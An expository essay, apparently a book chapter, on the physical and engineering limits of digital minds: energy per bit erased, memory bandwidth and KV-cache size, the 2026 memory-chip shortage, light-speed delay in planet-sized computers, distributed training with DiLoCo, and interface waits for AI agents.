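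A better machine could not erase a bit with less heat than Landauer's limit, because erasure turns two possible states into one and so reduces the entropy of the memory by k ln 2. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. In 2012, Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested this using a microscopic glass bead in a laser trap as a one-bit memory. As they erased the bit more slowly, the heat released fell towards the limit.

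Today's chips are far from this limit. Nvidia's H100, a common AI accelerator, can carry out about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws up to 700 watts. That is about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, or 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. This comparison overstates the gap, because multiplying two numbers takes many small logical steps, most of which discard information. If an operation erases 1,000 bits, the H100 uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy. Closing that gap would take 18 doublings of efficiency, or 36 years at one doubling every two years.

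GPT-3 uses 350 billion operations per token, so by the same figures an H100 at full speed would use roughly a quarter of a joule on the arithmetic for each token. A million tokens would take 0.07 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than a cent at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Real systems use more energy because chips seldom run at full speed, and moving data and cooling the chips also take energy. At Landauer's limit, with 1,000 erased bits per operation, a token would take about a millionth of a joule.

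Ordinary chips will probably stop well short of that, because heat also causes errors. Heat makes atoms and electrons jostle at random, and a bit keeps its value only if an energy barrier stops this jostling from flipping it. If the barrier has height E, the chance of a flip on each try is roughly e^(−E/kT). To get this chance below one in 10^15, the barrier has to be about 35 kT, or 50 times Landauer's limit. A chip that loses this much energy as heat whenever it changes a bit could still be about 5,000 times as energy-efficient as the H100.

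Because the limit depends on temperature, running computers very cold could save energy, but only where the surroundings are cold too, such as in deep space. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin could take a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300 kelvin. In 300-kelvin surroundings, however, a refrigerator has to pump the heat out, and even a perfect one uses enough energy to cancel the saving exactly.

### Computing without erasing

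Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and in principle a computer does not have to erase anything. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and that information is lost. A reversible gate has as many outputs as inputs and never gives the same output for two different inputs, so it could always run backwards. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that reversible steps are enough for any computation. The machine works out the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the calculation in reverse, which returns its working space to its original state without erasing it.

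There is no known minimum above zero for the energy lost in a reversible step. But Bennett's method for making a computation reversible takes about twice as many steps as the original computation and needs memory for all the intermediate results. The steps also have to be slow to save energy, because in the simplest designs the energy lost in each step is proportional to its speed.

Reversible computing changes the trade-off between fast minds and many minds. Suppose a power supply can run 10 reversible minds. At a tenth of the speed, each mind takes a tenth as many steps per second and loses a tenth as much energy per step, so it uses a hundredth of the power. The same supply can then run 1,000 minds, which together do ten times as much thinking. However, each slow mind occupies as much hardware as a fast one, so the operator needs a hundred times as many processors.

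Even a reversible computer has to erase some information, because it makes errors and correcting them involves recording what went wrong. These records pile up, and the computer eventually has to clear them to make room for more. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping at each step, the record contains about 0.00002 bits of information per bit per step, so clearing it takes at least 0.00002 times Landauer's limit. This is a tiny amount of energy, but a mind with trillions of bits has to use that much for each bit at every step for as long as it runs.

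A mind with a full memory can learn something new only by overwriting something old or getting more memory. It could avoid this by repeating the same thoughts in a loop, but most people would not consider such a life abundant.

Reversible AI chips are still a long way from the market, so improvements in ordinary chips are more relevant for the next few decades. If ordinary chips improve by the full factor of 5,000, the power that now runs one mind could run 5,000 similar ones, and the electricity bill for each would fall by 99.98%. But if the machine is full and more minds are waiting, an hour for one of them still means an hour less for another. That would change only if the machine had room to spare after everyone who wanted to run was running, just as the brook in Menger's village carries more water than the villagers need.

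## Memory and bandwidth

A processor does nothing useful while it waits for data, so a digital mind can have plenty of processor time and still run slowly. Its storage may be too small for everything it wants to keep, the memory the processor can reach quickly may be too small for its current work, or the link between that memory and the processor may be too slow.

Larger memories tend to be slower, as with the flash card and the high-bandwidth memory compared earlier. Nvidia's current AI system, Vera Rubin, combines several kinds of memory. The table uses Nvidia's figures for the GPU and figures from the industry blog Hashrate Index for the other two chips.

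| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one Groq 3 chip | 0.5 GB | 80,000 GB/s | 6 millionths of a second |
| Beside one Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 19,200 GB/s | 15 thousandths of a second |
| Attached to one Vera CPU | 1,500 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 1.25 seconds |

### The memory wall

Processors have improved faster than the memory that supplies their data, a widening gap that engineers call the memory wall. Ma and Patterson write that Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. To run at full speed, a 2022 GPU therefore had to do almost five times as much arithmetic with each byte it received as a 2012 GPU did.

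*XQuant* (2025), a paper on reducing memory traffic, compares a chip's peak arithmetic speed with its memory bandwidth by dividing the first by the second. The H100 can do 989 trillion operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, according to *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025), so it must do about 295 operations per byte to stay fully busy. A language model writing for a single user needs two operations for each two-byte weight, or about one per byte, so the chip would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for data.

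Reading a prompt is much more efficient than writing an answer, because the chip can use each weight on all the input tokens at once. *FengHuang* (2025) found that, for the language model Qwen3, writing needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as reading.

Fast memory has also become more expensive. Ma and Patterson report that the price of high-bandwidth memory rose by 35% per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, because manufacturers were stacking more layers of chips, which is difficult. Ordinary server memory became 46% cheaper between 2022 and 2025, but its progress is slowing. Memory chips used to quadruple in capacity every three to six years, and the latest quadrupling will take more than ten. High-bandwidth memory was getting more expensive even before the shortage of 2026, whereas the case for digital abundance assumes that the whole machine keeps getting cheaper.

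### What a conversation occupies

Each conversation needs its own key-value cache, on top of the weights that all users share. In each layer of the model, every token gets a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. To produce the next token, the model compares it with the keys of all the earlier ones and mixes their values according to how well they match. Each layer makes several of these comparisons in parallel, using separate "heads". The earlier keys and values do not change, so the model keeps them in the cache instead of calculating them again. The size of the cache is:

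bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value, and the head dimension is the length of each list. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek describes 8 heads with a dimension of 128 and two-byte values as a common design. With 80 layers, this gives:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

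A conversation of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a long novel, then needs about 43 gigabytes.

Suppose the model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes, and runs on one Rubin GPU. This leaves 148 gigabytes of the GPU's memory for caches. To generate one more token for each user, the GPU has to read the weights and every user's cache, which takes about 15 milliseconds when the memory is full.

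| Length of each conversation | Cache per user | Users who fit | Maximum tokens per second, all users together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 2.7 GB | 55 | 3,700 |
| 32,768 tokens | 10.7 GB | 13 | 890 |
| 131,072 tokens | 42.9 GB | 3 | 210 |

Three users with long conversations fill the machine's memory as fully as 55 users with short ones, and the machine produces about a seventeenth as many tokens for the three. A single conversation of a million tokens would not fit in memory.

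An AI agent that waits ten minutes for a reply uses no processor time, but unless the operator moves its 43-gigabyte cache, other users can't use that memory. Moving the cache to the CPU's memory takes about 0.04 seconds at that memory's full speed, and writing it to a flash card at 4 gigabytes per second would take 11 seconds. The agent then can't continue until the cache is moved back.

### The shortest time per token

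When a model serves one request alone, it has to read its weights once for every token it writes. This sets a minimum:

time per token ≥ bytes of weights read ÷ memory bandwidth

A Rubin GPU can read memory at 19,200 gigabytes a second, so reading the 140-gigabyte model takes at least 7.3 milliseconds per token. The model can write at most 137 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.035 milliseconds at the chip's peak 16-bit speed, so doing it ten times as fast would make almost no difference. A full cache of 131,072 tokens would add 43 gigabytes to read and raise the minimum time per token to 9.5 milliseconds.

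Reading from memory also uses energy. By Ma and Patterson's figures, a stack of high-bandwidth memory draws 40 watts to deliver 1,638 gigabytes a second, so reading 140 gigabytes takes about 3.4 joules. The arithmetic would take about 0.1 joules at the H100's efficiency.

An operator can lower the minimum time by adding chips. Eight GPUs could each read an eighth of the weights in under a thousandth of a second, although they would then have to exchange results. Groq 3 chips are faster still, but it takes 280 of them to hold a model that fills half of one Rubin GPU's memory.

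Model designers can also reduce the number of weights used for each token. A mixture-of-experts model consists partly of many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek's newest model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), has 552 billion weights in its main network but uses only 16 billion for each token it writes. At one byte per weight, a Rubin GPU could read those 16 billion in 0.8 thousandths of a second. But the next token may go through different experts, so all 552 billion have to stay in GPU memory, which takes at least two GPUs.

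Speculative decoding can also produce several tokens from each read of the weights. A small helper network predicts the next few tokens, five in DeepSeek's case, and the large model checks them together in one pass. If the large model accepts four of them, a single read of the weights has produced at least four tokens. The system therefore generates easy text faster than difficult text, where the helper's predictions are less accurate.

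### Making do with less memory

Batching is the oldest remedy, but it stops helping once the caches fill the memory. Users can share a cache only if their conversations begin with the same text, such as the same instructions or document.

Most recent research therefore tries to shrink the cache itself. *AnchorKV* (Khalaf, Shamshoum and colleagues, 2026) describes two common approaches. Eviction deletes tokens that seem unimportant, which causes errors if one of them matters later. Quantisation keeps every token but stores its numbers less precisely, which saves less space. The paper's own method stores a few tokens exactly and describes the rest by how they differ from the nearest of these. It made the cache 20 times smaller, and a model with about 70 billion weights kept 99% of its test score. With the same saving, the GPU in the table could hold 68 long conversations instead of three.

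Compression worked less well in *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026), which tested two reasoning models on 500 mathematics problems and used an existing method to compress their caches at a 25% rate. One model's answers became 39% longer and the other's 79% longer. Every extra token needs another pass through the model, so longer answers can use up much of what the smaller cache saves.

Compression can also damage a model's reasoning even when its answer is still correct. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) tested eleven compression methods and found that models often still reached the right answer on mathematics, science and medical calculations, while the reasoning behind it became invalid or easier to mislead. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that when a prompt contained several instructions, compression affected some more than others. A user might not notice that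 the model had stopped following one of them.

*Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026) found that compression often left accuracy intact, but that this depended strongly on the task. An operator that knows what its users will ask can probably compress a lot, while one that handles all kinds of requests has to be more careful.

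DeepSeek got much larger savings by designing the model around a small cache from the start. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, groups of layers share one cache, and most of the cached values take up four bits each. The model also uses sparse attention, so each layer attends to only 512 selected entries and the 128 most recent tokens. The main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what the previous version needed and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed. At that size, 131,072 tokens need 0.12 gigabytes instead of 43. Lengthening the context from about 4,000 tokens to a million increases the arithmetic per token by only a quarter.

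This is the best evidence in this area for digital abundance. With a better design, memory that limited a machine to three users can serve more than a thousand. However, DeepSeek measured the quality of its own model, and it calls the losses from its shortcuts negligible or marginal, not zero. It also says it wanted a smaller cache so that agents could work on longer tasks, which will use some of the freed space.

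AI systems can also keep some data in slower, cheaper memory. DeepSeek stores the main caches of past conversations on solid-state drives or in the CPU's memory for at least 72 hours, so that it doesn't have to process a returning user's text again. It also gave the model lookup tables with 196 billion additional numbers, which can stay in the CPU's memory while the model is in use. The entries a token needs depend only on the text so far, so the system can fetch them before the model reaches the step that uses them. This doesn't work for data when the need for it only becomes clear partway through a computation.

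### The memory-chip shortage of 2026

In 2026, companies building AI data centres wanted far more memory than manufacturers could supply. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the standard type of working memory, was 369% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Shipments had grown by only about 4%, so the average price must have risen to roughly four and a half times its level a year earlier. The market research firm TrendForce estimated in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that memory would take up 47% of large cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

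High-bandwidth memory and ordinary memory compete for the same factories, so other buyers went without. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* describes an American defence supplier that had ordered servers months in advance. Days after hearing they were on their way, it learned that the seller had diverted them to a "more important order". Motorola halved the storage in a new phone, and the price of an Xbox console rose by a third.

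Forecasts disagree about how long the shortage will last. SK Hynix, the world's second-largest memory maker, expects it to continue through 2030 (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). In October it already had long-term contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. The chairman of its parent group said in March that securing more silicon wafers takes at least four to five years (Tom's Hardware, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*). Analysts cited in Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* expect the supply of high-bandwidth memory to cover only about 60% of demand at the end of 2027.

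TrendForce expects relief sooner. In its main scenario, described in Digitec's *Trendforce*, DRAM prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from early 2028. Electronics makers can hardly absorb further price rises, Chinese cloud companies have reduced their orders, and new factories should open by 2028. If demand for servers weakens further, prices could start to fall in late 2027.

As Digitec points out, the forecasts differ partly because TrendForce is predicting the price of conventional DRAM, while the manufacturers mean the whole memory market, including high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers also negotiate better prices when customers expect a long shortage, which is a reason to treat 2030 as the late end of the range. But customers who sign contracts years ahead evidently take the manufacturers' warning seriously. The memory industry has often swung from shortage to glut and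 could do so again.

### How much information matter can hold

Better manufacturing could keep making memory denser for a long time. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, cites a design by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler that stores each bit as either a hydrogen or a fluorine atom attached to a carbon atom. Including the space for reading equipment, the design needs about 10 atoms per bit. At the density of diamond, it would hold about 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre, enough to store GPT-3's weights almost two billion times.

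Physics allows far more than this in principle. A region of limited size and energy has only a finite number of states that anyone could tell apart, because quantum uncertainty blurs the finest differences. The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, turns this into a maximum amount of information, I, in bits:

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

E is the total energy inside the region, including the energy equivalent of its mass, and R is its radius. ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For an object with a mass of M kilograms and a radius of R metres, the bound is about 2.6 × 10^43 × M × R bits. A diamond ball with a radius of one centimetre weighs about 15 grams, so it could contain no more than about 4 × 10^39 bits. Drexler's molecules would store about 2 × 10^22 bits in the same volume.

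The Bekenstein bound rules out infinite memory in a finite space, whatever the technology, but it does not provide a way to reach that limit. Sandberg calculates that a single proton could hold up to 44 bits, but nobody knows how to write them. He also gives a much stricter limit for memory made of ordinary particles. One kilogram of light in a one-litre box could hold about 2 × 10^31 bits, whereas the Bekenstein bound would allow about 10^42.

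The sugar cube holds about 625 billion gigabytes. A Rubin GPU running at its full bandwidth of 19,200 gigabytes per second would need about a year to read it all once.

More channels would shorten that year, and engineers are moving processors closer to memory or into the same chip. Ma and Patterson estimate that this gives two to ten times as much bandwidth per watt. But processors inside a memory chip leave less room for storage, and stacked chips are harder to cool because they have less surface for their volume.

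A good index would save a digital mind most of the work of searching a whole library for one book. But an index a thousandth the size of the sugar cube's contents would still fill the fast memory of about two million Rubin GPUs. If the mind kept the index in slow storage, it would have to wait for every search. Either way, it would have to load the notes it found into fast memory before it could think about them, and if that memory were full, it would have to remove something else to make room.

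## Signal delay and the size of a fast mind

An operator who runs short of processors, memory or bandwidth can buy more, but no amount of money can reduce delay below the limit set by the speed of light. A second cable between London and Sydney doubles the data that can cross each second, but it doesn't make a short message arrive any sooner.

Anders Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2019), writes that communication has essentially reached its limit, the speed of light, while processors are still far from theirs. Radio waves travel at almost the speed of light and signals in optical fibre at about 70% of it, so even a perfect replacement for fibre would shorten the wait by less than a third. Processors could still become many orders of magnitude faster, and each speed-up would let a mind do more thinking while it waits for the same message.

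### The same wait at different speeds

A mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human goes through 1,000 seconds of thought in one real second. Therefore:

subjective delay = real delay × speed-up

Two places on Earth can be at most about 20,000 km apart. A signal takes about 0.1 seconds to cover that distance in optical fibre.

| Speed of the mind, compared with a human | Subjective wait for a signal to cross 20,000 km | Farthest source that can reply within 0.1 subjective seconds |
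|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 15,000 km |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 15 km |
| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 15 metres |

The last column assumes that signals travel at the full speed of light and that the reply takes no time to produce. At a million times human speed, 0.1 subjective seconds is a ten-millionth of a real second. Light travels 30 metres in that time, and the signal has to go out and back, so the source can be at most 15 metres away.

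A neuron's cycle takes about a millisecond and a chip's takes about a nanosecond, a speed-up of roughly a million. Whole minds may never be sped up that much. The language model in the previous section wrote at most 137 tokens a second, or about 14 tokens in the time a signal takes to cross 20,000 km of fibre.

Delay matters more to such a model if its parts are far apart. Suppose an operator keeps the first half of the model's layers in one data centre and the second half in another, 4,000 km away. For every token, the intermediate results have to travel to the second site, and the new token has to come back before the model can start on the next one. The round trip takes 38 milliseconds, so the model writes at most 22 tokens a second instead of 137. More bandwidth would hardly help, because each crossing carries only about 10,000 numbers. But the operator can use both halves for other people's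 requests while the data is in transit, so the machines may produce as much as before, although each user waits longer.

Delay also makes nearby space scarce. Minds running at a million times human speed that all wanted quick replies from the same database would have to fit within 15 metres of it. A ball of that radius has a volume of about 14,000 cubic metres, less than six Olympic swimming pools. If the minds doubled their speed, the radius would halve and the volume would shrink to an eighth.

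### Planet-sized computers

In his 1999 paper, Sandberg asked how large a single thinking machine could usefully be. He considered four limits: how densely engineers can pack components, how fast each component can switch, how long signals take to travel between them, and how the machine gets energy and loses heat. Components cannot become smaller and faster forever, so a more powerful machine eventually needs more of them working in parallel. Placing them close together reduces signal delay but makes heat harder to remove.

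He measured delay with a ratio:

S = length ÷ (signal speed × time per step)

S is the number of steps a component can carry out while a signal crosses the machine. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at around 100 metres a second, and a neuron's cycle takes about a millisecond, so S is about 1. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculated the maximum size of a machine that light can cross within one step. If each step takes a nanosecond, the maximum radius is 15 centimetres. A planet-sized machine could carry out only about 25 steps a second.

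Most signals do not have to cross the whole machine. The average distance between two random points in a ball of radius R is 36R/35, slightly more than the radius. If c is the speed of light, the average delay is 36R/35c. The Earth has a radius of 6,371 km, so for an Earth-sized computer this gives:

36 × 6,371 ÷ (35 × 299,792) ≈ 0.022 seconds

A mind at human speed could easily tolerate a delay of 22 milliseconds. The human mind as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds to act, so Sandberg estimated in 1999 that a similar mind could spread over 30,000 km, more than twice the diameter of the Earth, before delays began to slow it. At 1,000 times human speed, the 22 milliseconds would feel like 22 seconds, and at a million times human speed, like six hours.

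Gravity also limits size. Sandberg estimates that the pressure inside a solid diamond ball would crush the crystal if the radius exceeded about 9,760 km. A ball half as dense could have twice the radius and four times the mass. It could hold perhaps four times as many processors, but signals would take twice as long to cross it.

Heat is usually a much tighter limit. A ball produces heat throughout its volume but radiates it only from its surface, so doubling the radius produces eight times the heat but only quadruples the surface. According to *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a machine that gives off as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain could have a radius of 2 km if it could run at 3,600 kelvin, a temperature at which ordinary matter melts. At 1,000 kelvin, the temperature Sandberg used in 1999, the same formula gives a radius of 12 metres.

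Pipes can carry heat out of a larger machine, but they take up space and push the processors further apart. In one of Sandberg's examples, a spherical computer with a 1 km radius needs more than 99% of its volume for cooling if its circuits run at full speed. At 3% of full speed, the circuits give off a thousandth of the heat, and processors can fill 86% of the sphere.

The appendix to the 1999 paper describes a design called Zeus, a nearly solid ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processing nodes are 0.3 millimetres across and switch in a trillionth of a second, the time light takes to travel that distance. Each node has about 100 links. Only about one in a hundred links goes to a distant part of the machine, but these would still fill almost the entire ball. The nodes would form a layer 1,350 metres deep at the surface, with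 wiring underneath. A signal between two random nodes would take about 0.04 seconds, long enough for each to switch 40 billion times.

Zeus runs at 4 kelvin to avoid errors from heat. At that temperature, the whole planet-sized machine can radiate only about 10 gigawatts, roughly the power used by ten of today's largest AI data centres, so it has to rely almost entirely on reversible computing.

Sandberg's second design is a swarm of machines around the Sun at the Earth's distance. It would have about 3,000 trillion times as much power as Zeus, but a signal between two distant nodes would take 11 minutes on average.

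### Splitting up, predicting and slowing down

A defender of very large minds can reply that their parts do not have to stay synchronised. Sandberg points out that the human brain already works this way. Fast low-level systems handle most perception and behaviour, and slower high-level systems intervene when needed, yet people still experience themselves as a single self. He conjectures that a larger mind could have many more levels, with fast modules at the bottom and slow ones at the top.

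This reduces the mind's central control, because a module on the far side of a planet has to act before news of a problem can reach the centre. Sandberg compares this with an empire. If a province can raise an army before troops from the capital arrive, the capital can no longer hold it by force. The emperor can give local governors the power to respond quickly, but a governor with an army can also rebel. When local processing gets faster and communication does not, the parts have more reason to break away.

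A module could also predict what a distant part will do, act on the prediction, and correct any mistakes when the real message arrives. Speculative decoding similarly guesses tokens and then checks them. But a better prediction requires simulating more of the distant part, and a perfect one could require a full running copy, with its own processors and memory. Even a full copy could not predict information that has reached only the distant part, such as a reading from a sensor there. Later corrections also cannot undo irreversible actions the module has already taken.

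The simplest way to cope with signal delay is to run more slowly. A slow mind does not feel slow to itself, like the slow Copies in *Permutation City*, and reversible circuits use less energy at lower speeds. But slowing down can make a machine less unified if its designer uses the energy saving to build a bigger one. By the formulas in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, circuits running at about 3% of full speed give off a thousandth of the heat, so the machine's radius can grow 1,000-fold. The distance a signal covers in one step grows only about 32-fold. The machine then contains about 32,000 times as many regions that can stay in step internally but not with each other.

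Slowing down also uses up time, which Sandberg calls "a non-renewable resource". An operator can replace a broken processor but cannot recover lost time. A faster process produces more in the same period or frees time for something else. It can also change which event happens first. For example, Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them, and the same warning a minute later could be worthless. A mind that missed the chance to stop a train could not make up for it by running faster the next day. Even the value of a discovery depends on time. Someone else would probably have made it eventually, so the discoverer's contribution is that people have the answer sooner.

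Some of the value of speed comes at other people's expense. In financial markets, Sandberg cites claims that a lead of one millisecond can be worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. If every trader became a millisecond faster, nobody would gain a lead. A signal in fibre travels about 210 km in a millisecond, so a trader could also gain the lead by moving that much closer to the exchange, where space is limited.

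### One mind or several

There is probably no exact delay at which one mind becomes several. It helps to compare the delay with the time available for a decision. Parts that can consult each other before they have to act can decide together, but if each part has to act many times before it hears from the others, they are more like colleagues. A planet-sized mind might therefore plan the next century as a single mind, while thousands of its parts answer messages separately.

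Delay alone does not create a second mind. It also matters how much each part can do by itself. Your spinal cord pulls your hand away from a hot stove before you feel the pain, but we don't think of it as another person, because it has no plans or beliefs of its own.

If a mind ran at a million times human speed with one half on each side of the Earth, a message from one half would take 28 subjective hours to reach the other, and the sender would wait more than two days for a reply. Each half would live through almost two subjective years in one real minute. If each could reason, remember and make plans alone, they would seem more like two people who write to each other than like two halves of a brain.

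These letters could, however, be far richer than human ones. With enough bandwidth, each half could send the other all its new memories, and the two could merge every few days. This would keep them closer than any two people, but they would have to reconcile whatever they had learned, decided or promised since the last merge. AI developers face a simpler version of this problem when they train one model in several places.

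### Training one model in many places

Training improves a model's weights in steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how the weights should change, and combine their results before the next step starts. Within a step, each layer has to wait for the one before it. Adding chips can speed up the work within a layer but cannot remove these waits.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a three-month training run could get before the waits used up all the time. They assumed a model with 100 blocks of layers, where each block needs four matrix multiplications per step, one after another, and each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication. The minimum time for a step is then:

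4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

Three months is long enough for about 2 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens per step, they found that no number of chips could complete a run of more than about 2 × 10^31 operations in that time. Adding chips still speeds up a cluster that is short of bandwidth, although each one contributes less, but it gives no further speedup at the latency limit.

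The largest training runs at the time used around 10^26 operations, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected bandwidth to become a serious problem at about 10^28. Money could also run out well before training runs reached the latency limit. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 operations would have cost over a trillion dollars.

The limit is also much less firm than the speed of light. Light travels 2.7 km in 9 microseconds, so most of that time probably goes on starting calculations and passing messages through network hardware. If engineers made these delays ten times shorter, the limit would rise a hundredfold. Developers could also raise the limit by using fewer layers, or larger batches and therefore fewer steps. But beyond a certain size, adding more text to a batch hardly improves the update. Nobody knew how quickly batches could grow with models. Under the most optimistic assumption,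 the limit rose to 3 × 10^36 operations, which would take more energy than the world uses in a year.

Distance adds to the delay when the chips are at different sites. The round trip between sites 4,000 km apart takes 38 milliseconds, more than ten times the minimum step. Bandwidth is often the more immediate obstacle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes training a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links that carried 2–5 gigabits a second. At two bytes per weight, sending the whole model once over such a link would take between 38 and 96 seconds, far too long to do at every step.

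The developers used a version of DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model on different text and the copies merge only occasionally. Merging once every 100 steps cuts communication about a hundredfold. But according to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), reducing communication this way makes the merges worse. The copies also drift apart between merges, and *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) warns that training can become unstable if a merge fails.

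Google's researchers went further in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) and let the copies train without waiting for each other. Each copy keeps training while it sends pieces of its weights to a central program, which merges the pieces it has received and sends the results back, so the copies work with slightly outdated information. This method used about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and models with up to 9 billion weights scored about as well as models the team trained conventionally. Failures also wasted less computing time. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training.

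In one experiment, the team trained eight copies on a mix of faster and slower chips, using three different merging rules. The results show how much the copies still needed to wait.

| When the central program merged | Useful working time | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all eight copies had reported | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one copy had reported | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
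| After one copy had reported and the others had a short grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace period, the program often merged only one copy at a time, and the model became much worse at understanding images. A short wait, within time the chips were already using, restored almost all of the lost performance.

This is good evidence that a learning system can stay unified despite some delay, at least for models of this size. But training is an easy case, because every copy starts from the same weights, pursues the same objective and regularly replaces its weights with the merged ones. Two halves of a mind that had spent a subjective year on different projects would have much more to reconcile.

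## Interfaces with people, tools and the physical world

A designer can reduce delays between parts of a system by moving the parts closer together, but a digital mind also has to wait for websites, instruments and people that its designer does not control. An interface is any channel through which a system acts on or learns about something outside itself. A mind with more processors than it can use may still get little done if its interfaces are slow, crowded or closed.

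### Speed, capacity and access

Suppose an AI agent at a hospital wants a blood test for a patient. One limit is speed, because the laboratory's machine takes 40 minutes to analyse a sample, however fast the agent thinks. Another is capacity, because the machine holds 50 samples and the agent may have to wait for a free place on a busy morning. The third is access, because a doctor has to approve the test. A second machine would shorten the wait for a place, but the analysis would still take 40 minutes and the agent would still need approval.

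Digital interfaces have the same limits. A sensor that reports once a minute limits speed, a website that accepts 60 requests a minute from each customer limits capacity, and a password limits access. Screens designed for people mostly limit speed. To press a button, an agent may have to take a screenshot, find the button, click it and take another screenshot to check the result. A program with a direct connection could send one short message instead.

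Some of these limits are artificial. A website's owner may cap requests because the servers are full, or to sell a more expensive subscription. In the second case, the owner could lift the cap at almost no cost.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. Let p be the share of the original time that goes on the part that gets faster, and s how many times faster that part becomes:

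overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are waiting for replies. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times as fast, it takes 5.4 minutes, but the waiting still takes 10 hours:

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 9.9

The whole job is then only 9.9 times as fast. Thinking a million times as fast would save about five more minutes, and no thinking speed could make the job more than 10 times as fast. But halving the waiting would save five hours and make the job 19.6 times as fast.

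Those 10 hours would feel like more than a year to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed. Amdahl's law limits how soon one job finishes, but the mind could work on other jobs in the meantime. Those jobs may need the same interface, however. If 1,000 agents all ask the same person for a decision that takes two minutes, the last agent gets its answer after more than 33 hours of that person's work.

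### Where agents spend their time

OSWorld is a set of 369 ordinary computer tasks for testing AI agents. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two agents on 39 of them. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person under 30 seconds. The agents spent almost all their time planning and checking. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions used about 1% of one agent's time and 3% of the other's, so by Amdahl's law, instant planning and checking could have made the second agent up to 30 times as fast.

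Newer agents spend less time thinking, so the interface accounts for a larger share of the time each task takes. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 OSWorld tasks, which took 89.5 seconds each on average. The computer took 12.7 of those seconds, or 14%, to carry out actions and return screenshots. Even if the model thought instantly, the agent would be at most about seven times as fast.

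Much of this wait was unnecessary, because standard test software pauses for two seconds after every action. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection that cut the computer's share from 12.7 seconds to 0.3. Each task then took 99 seconds, rather than the roughly 77 it would have taken if nothing else had changed, because screenshots now arrived before programs had redrawn the screen. In one case, the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot without the window in it, and requested another 5.8 seconds later. Amdahl's law applies only when speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest unchanged, which was not the case here. This problem will probably not last, because a model could learn to wait a tenth of a second before requesting a screenshot.

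Other kinds of agents spend much more of their time outside the model. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten applications in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*. In five of them, tools and other software took at least as much time as the language model. *AgentCgroup* (2026) and *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) also found that agents that run commands on a computer spend a large share of their time outside the model. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found smaller shares in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, with the highest on tasks that needed web searches.

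| Study | Work | Share of time outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Abhyankar and colleagues | Desktop tasks | 1–3% |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Desktop tasks | At least 14% |
| Yuan and colleagues | General assistant tasks | Up to 29% |
| *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* | Several, including command-line tasks | 13–48% |
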